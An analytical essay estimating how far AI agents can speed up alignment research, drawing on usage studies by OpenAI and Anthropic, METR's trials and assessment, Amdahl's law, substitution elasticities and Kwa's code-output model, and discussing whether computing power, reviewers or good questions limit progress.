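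These interviews were about capabilities research, where a single experiment can use a large share of a company's computers. Small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, and many alignment experiments are small. In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, each training run took about 30 minutes. Coding therefore probably took up more of an alignment researcher's time than the interviews suggest, at least until agents began to write most of the code.

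### What scientists ask AI to do

More recent evidence covers many more people but doesn't measure their hours. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A Chinese summary of the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), gives the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication.

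After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did this most often for writing, at 38%, compared with 34% for research software. These rates aren't a reliable measure of ChatGPT's mistakes. A scientist may ask for another draft because they dislike the tone, and one who doesn't follow up may have checked the answer elsewhere or missed an error. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which fits with such work being harder to hand over.

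The scientists also used ChatGPT for some of the judgment that the proposed division leaves to people. In about 23% of messages about research ideas, they asked it to propose a question, and in another 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had.

To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI's researchers had an automatic tool sort the messages, so nobody could read the messages to check the categories. The scientists had also chosen to join the plan, and those who didn't may use AI differently.

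Anthropic did a similar study of Claude but counted sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports 128,914 sessions in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A session might be one quick question or a full day of programming, so the totals can't be converted into hours. Scientists also used Claude most where it already worked well, not on the problems they considered hardest. Records of AI use can therefore leave out much of the work that people still do themselves.

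### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a researcher on the flattery study spends five hours at work as follows (the figures are invented):

| What the researcher does | Hours | Messages to AI | Tokens AI writes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the abstract with AI help | 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sets an agent to work on the sweep | 0.5 | 1 | 400,000 | 800 |
| Reads transcripts alone | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

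The researcher spends 70% of the time reading transcripts, but this work doesn't appear in the columns for messages, tokens or code. Writing accounts for 95% of the messages, and the sweep accounts for 98% of the tokens and all of the code. OpenAI's figures count tokens for its own researchers and messages for academic scientists, so they also miss time spent on work like reading transcripts.

Counting hours can also mislead, because a step that takes little work may hold up the whole project. The researcher may spend only half an hour on the 12 training runs, but if the runs wait two days for a free GPU, that delays the analysis by two days. A half-hour decision about whether to drop a run can cause the same delay if the only person who can make it is away.

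The answer also depends on whether researchers have already delegated the work. Suppose someone working without AI spends 16 of 40 hours, or 40%, on coding. The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that coding without AI would take 2.83 times as long. At that rate, AI would cut the 16 hours to 5.7, and if the other 24 hours stayed the same, coding would take up 19% of the shorter week. A time study done today could therefore find little coding even if the research needed just as much code. To find the delegable share, we need to know how long each step would take without AI.

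### Do people know how much time AI saves them?

The most direct test is a randomized trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR's researchers also labeled screen recordings from the trial, which give some direct data on how the programmers spent their time. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Someone who remembers only how quickly the code appeared could easily overlook the time added by these other steps.

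The programmers used AI tools from early 2025, so we can't use the 19% slowdown to judge current tools. METR tried to measure the effect again with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that it couldn't get a reliable estimate. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so leaving them out would understate its benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once and did other work in the meantime, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

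The raw results suggested that AI saved returning programmers about 18% of their time and new ones about 4%, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR's researchers thought the true saving was probably larger.

The 251 scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that their work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. Their estimates were highest for coding and lowest, at 1.35 times, for managing research. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures because people are poor at judging their own productivity, especially AI enthusiasts (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). The same doubt applies to the survey in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), in which scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week.

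The scientists may well be right that AI speeds up coding more than management, even if both numbers are too high. The most common difficulty they reported, named by about 45%, was the time it takes to check and correct AI output.

### A rough estimate for alignment projects

Without a time study of alignment research, the shares of time given below are guesses. They cover an empirical project like the flattery study and a conceptual project, such as working out what evidence would show that a model isn't scheming, where the only code is a small simulation. The hours are those a researcher would need without AI. A step is "delegable" if an agent could do it and a person could check it with much less effort than doing it.

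| Activity | Empirical: share of hours | Empirical: part delegable | Conceptual: share of hours | Conceptual: part delegable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and planning | 10% | 0–10% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Reading | 10% | 30–60% | 25% | 30–60% |
| Preparing data and writing code | 25% | 70–90% | 5% | 70–90% |
| Running and fixing experiments | 20% | 70–90% | 0% | – |
| Analysis, interpretation and argument | 15% | 30–50% | 35% | 0–10% |
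| Writing | 10% | 30–60% | 15% | 10–30% |
| Meetings | 10% | 0–10% | 10% | 0–10% |
| **Whole project** | **100%** | **42–62%** | **100%** | **13–30%** |

The figures for code and experiments are high because, by Leike's account, agents already do most of this work at Anthropic. They are below 100% because some lines of code, such as the one that counts a refusal as a falsehood, determine what the study measures. An agent can find papers and extract numbers from them, but the researcher still has to read the few papers that matter most. In the empirical project, an agent can compute the results and draft the methods section from the plan and the code. In the conceptual project, working out the argument and writing it down are often the same activity, so an agent can take over less of the writing.

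The empirical estimate depends most on the share of time spent coding and running experiments. If these took 30% of the hours instead of 45%, and the other activities grew in proportion, the delegable share would be about 34–54%. If they took 60%, it would be about 50–70%. A range of 40–60% seems reasonable for a typical empirical project, though a project that mostly reruns existing tests could be well above it. For a conceptual project, 10–30% seems reasonable, and the main uncertainty is how much reading a researcher can safely skip.

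Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August is lower than the empirical range. Both can be right, because the estimate covers far more than alignment experiments and leaves out work that Claude helped with but didn't lead. It also describes what people had delegated by then, which may be less than they could have.

The researcher saves only part of the delegated hours. In the earlier example of a 10-hour sweep, delegation saved 6.5 hours. If every delegable step saved the same 65%, a researcher would save about 27–40% of the hours in the empirical project and 8–19% in the conceptual one. These estimates don't account for errors that the checks miss. The conceptual figures are probably too high, because checking a summary of a difficult paper can take almost as long as reading the paper.

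An alignment team could replace these guesses with data without much effort. Chan and colleagues point out that screen-tracking software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, which may be a large part of conceptual work. Instead, the team could message researchers at random moments and ask what they are doing. If ten people answered five times a day for 20 working days, the team would have 1,000 answers. An activity that took up 30% of their time would show up as roughly 27–33%, or a somewhat wider range if the ten people divide their time very differently. To estimate how many hours the work would take without AI, the team would also need to do a few randomly chosen tasks without it, and METR's experience suggests researchers may refuse.

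## Does the remaining human work limit the pace of research?

Even if agents did 60% of the work in an empirical project instantly, a researcher would still have to do the other 40%, so the project could finish at most two and a half times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

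Let p be the share of the work that people can delegate and s how many times faster agents do it. Let c be the extra time for specifying and checking, as a share of the time the whole project would take without AI. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s + c of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c).

For a project that would take 100 hours by hand, with p = 0.6, this gives:

| | Human steps | Delegated steps | Specifying and checking | Total hours | Speed-up |
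|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ten times as fast, no checking | 40 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Agents ten times as fast, with checking | 40 | 6 | 15 | 61 | 1.6 |
| Instant agents, no checking | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Instant agents, with checking | 40 | 0 | 15 | 55 | 1.8 |

The estimate of 15 hours may be too low. In the earlier example of a 12-run sweep, specifying, checking and correcting took 3.5 hours for every 10 hours of delegated work. At that rate they would take 21 hours here, and the speed-up would be only 1.5.

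Once agents are ten times as fast, making them instant saves only 6 more hours, while halving the time for specifying and checking saves 7.5. A team would then gain more from better ways of checking than from faster agents. For a conceptual project where people can delegate only 20% of the work, even instant agents that needed no checking would speed up the project by a factor of just 1.25.

### When cheap experiments replace careful thought

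In Amdahl's law, the amount of human work in a project is fixed, but researchers can change how they work when experiments become easy to run. Suppose the flattery team has four explanations for a result. It could spend a day working out which is most promising and test that one, or it could have an agent test all four overnight, which would take more code but less thinking by the team.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. At high values they are more like butter and margarine. If we ignore the time for specifying and checking, a standard economic model gives

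speed-up = [p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law without c. At σ = 1, where the formula as written would divide by zero, the speed-up approaches s^p. With p = 0.6, small changes in σ make a large difference:

| σ | Speed-up when agents are ten times as fast | Speed-up when agents are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | No limit |
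| 2 | 6.4 | No limit |

Human work therefore limits the pace of research only if σ is below 1, and even then the limit may be high. σ probably differs between kinds of research. When a score reliably identifies good ideas, an agent can try hundreds of ideas and a researcher needs to think less about each. But running the flattery test a thousand times wouldn't help anyone decide whether it measures honesty.

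### What does eight times as much code imply?

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce to estimate how much faster they work. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the other half.

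If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, a researcher's output could only double even if code took no time to write, because the other work, which had taken half their time, would then take all of it. Twice as many projects would need only twice as much code, which would not explain an eightfold increase. So if the new code is as useful as the old and researchers divide their time sensibly, they must be using code in place of some other work.

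Kwa then calculates what else would have to be true for each value of σ:

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. At σ = 0.5, extra code adds little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. At σ = 2, coding is only 4.8 times as fast, but code is so useful that researchers spend most of their time on it. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible because people at Anthropic probably still spend more than 17% of their time coding. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5, after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant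 code the most.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI often writes more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Applying the 1.8 to Anthropic reduces the estimated speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so wordier code can't explain most of the rise to 8 times by mid-2026.

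That reply doesn't account for code of little value. People at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and this kind of code may well multiply as coding gets easier. Suppose AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly useless. The eightfold rise in code output then shrinks to about 2.7, and the speed-up to 1.6. If coding used to take 60% of researchers' time, code output could rise 2.5-fold even under a strict bottleneck, so a 2.7-fold rise is hardly proof that researchers have substituted code for thought.

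People may also write more code because coding has become more fun, and many of the people who merge code at Anthropic probably build products instead of doing research. Kwa acknowledges that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written a few months earlier, estimates that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast.

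### Signs that a human limit already binds

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match either. If coding were half the work of making software, Kwa's simplest formula would predict 1.7 times as much output from 2.8 times as much code, well above the 1.3 times that the releases suggest. The comparison is rough because 180% is the largest increase found, and releases range from minor fixes to new products. Still, it's a good reason to doubt that eight times as much code means nearly three times as much research.

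Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 US and UK scientists and concluded that the bottleneck in research is moving toward physical experiments and validation. The scientists said they mostly put the nearly seven hours a week that AI saved them back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and leaning toward safer questions.

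Research can speed up even while its backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI lets it have 30 ideas and test 20, it tests twice as many, but its backlog grows by ten a month. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, much of the backlog comes from laboratory work, where AI helps less. Alignment researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they do have to check their results, so the part of the finding about checking is more relevant to them.

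The claims about alignment research itself are mostly opinions. Africa sees formulating questions and choosing directions as the main bottleneck, and reports that three of the team's five research agendas still lacked the right precise questions in March 2026. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments and should invest in those with good research judgment. Anthropic, drawing on its work with automated alignment researchers, has named designing evaluations as the bottleneck. In April 2026, the company also said that AI had sped up its research mainly in engineering execution rather than research judgment.

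These claims fit the evidence that agents are better at running experiments than at directing a whole project. But even if AI can't choose the right question, it can help people look for one. Africa expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast by suggesting many versions of a question for a person to evaluate. If AI doubled the speed of all the human steps in the 100-hour project, they would take 20 hours instead of 40. With 15 hours of specifying and checking, the speed-up for the whole project would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 times.

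### Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast

The strongest evidence that human work doesn't tightly limit the pace of research comes from capabilities research. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

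The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

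There is little public evidence about bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which limits METR considered or how close Anthropic is to any of them.

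Some of the interviews suggest that easy experiments are replacing thought. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a researcher who told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because setting one up took a day or two. With AI, they try far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of it was due to AI.

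How much faster would researchers have to work to double the pace of progress? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times, in three steps:

1. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
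2. Better methods come from both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. This raises the estimate to about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa cites, raises labor's speed-up to the power of 0.55, so researchers would need to work only 3.5 times as fast.

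Even a speed-up of 3.5 is hard to reconcile with people doing a fixed 40% of the work, which would limit the speed-up to 2.5. Under Amdahl's law, people would have to delegate at least 71% of the work to reach 3.5 and at least 90% to reach 10, even if agents worked instantly and nobody checked their output. If METR's estimate is about right and AI caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's researchers may be delegating work that is hard to check, AI may be speeding up the steps they still do themselves, or experiments that take little effort may be replacing some of their thinking.

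The pace of research apparently doubled while people were still doing essential work. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

### Why alignment research may not speed up as much

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where a program or a grader can check whether a model has succeeded. Researchers on such tasks can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score. Alignment work on failures that have good tests can speed up in the same way, as Anthropic's August experiment suggests. But a benchmark index that rises twice as fast is little evidence that people now decide faster whether a low deception score reflects honesty.

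If capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research, AI could leave less time for alignment even while helping alignment researchers. Suppose a dangerous capability was two years away at the old pace and now arrives in one. In that year, an empirical alignment team with a speed-up of 1.6 would do 1.6 years' worth of work, and a conceptual team with a speed-up of 1.15 would do 1.15 years' worth. Both would be less prepared than if AI had sped up neither capabilities nor alignment research. Hiring could make up some of the difference, but experienced researchers are scarce.

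The split of computing power between capabilities and safety research also matters. METR had planned to check this split at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether alignment teams have enough computing power to run the extra experiments that agents can now prepare.

### Computing power, reviewers or good questions?

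Once agents write most of an alignment team's code, a shortage of GPUs, reviewers, or questions worth asking could limit the pace of its research. Suppose agents can prepare 50 experiments a week, the GPUs can run 40, and people can properly review 10. Doubling the number of reviewers would double the number of reviewed results, while buying more GPUs wouldn't increase it.

Reviewers' time probably limits small experiments more than computing power does. A training run in Anthropic's August experiment took about 30 minutes, while interpreting the flattery study takes a person about three hours. For experiments on a company's largest models, computing power could easily matter more. Kwa says that AI companies' computing power is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply the total input to research by about 1.6 each year even if researchers got no faster.

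A team could start by recording how long each experiment waits and what it is waiting for:

| What the team sees | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| Experiments wait for GPUs, and people check results the same day | Computing power |
| GPUs are free, and finished results wait for days | Reviewers' time |
| GPUs are free, and no results are waiting | Good questions |

These records can mislead. Agents can always find something to run, so a team without a good question may still have a long GPU queue full of reruns and minor variations. Reviewers may also clear their queue by approving results they have barely read.

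A better test would change one resource at a time. A company with 20 alignment teams could give each team extra GPU time in some months and an extra reviewer in others, in random order. It would count how many of each month's conclusions could be independently replicated. If the extra reviewers helped more, human checking would be the tighter limit. This wouldn't show whether the teams were asking the right questions, since trivial conclusions can also be replicated.

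For a whole company, the most useful missing figure is the share of their time that researchers now spend coding. If it is still about half, code and other work can substitute for each other fairly well. If it has dropped sharply, Kwa's model implies that the other work is closer to a true bottleneck. To test the assumption about wordy code, Anthropic could have a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then compare how much each sample shrinks.

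Benchmark trends show changes only after a company has built a better model. METR (2026) also points out that estimating how much of a trend is due to AI requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and training compute. Similar estimates for alignment would be harder because no index measures its progress.
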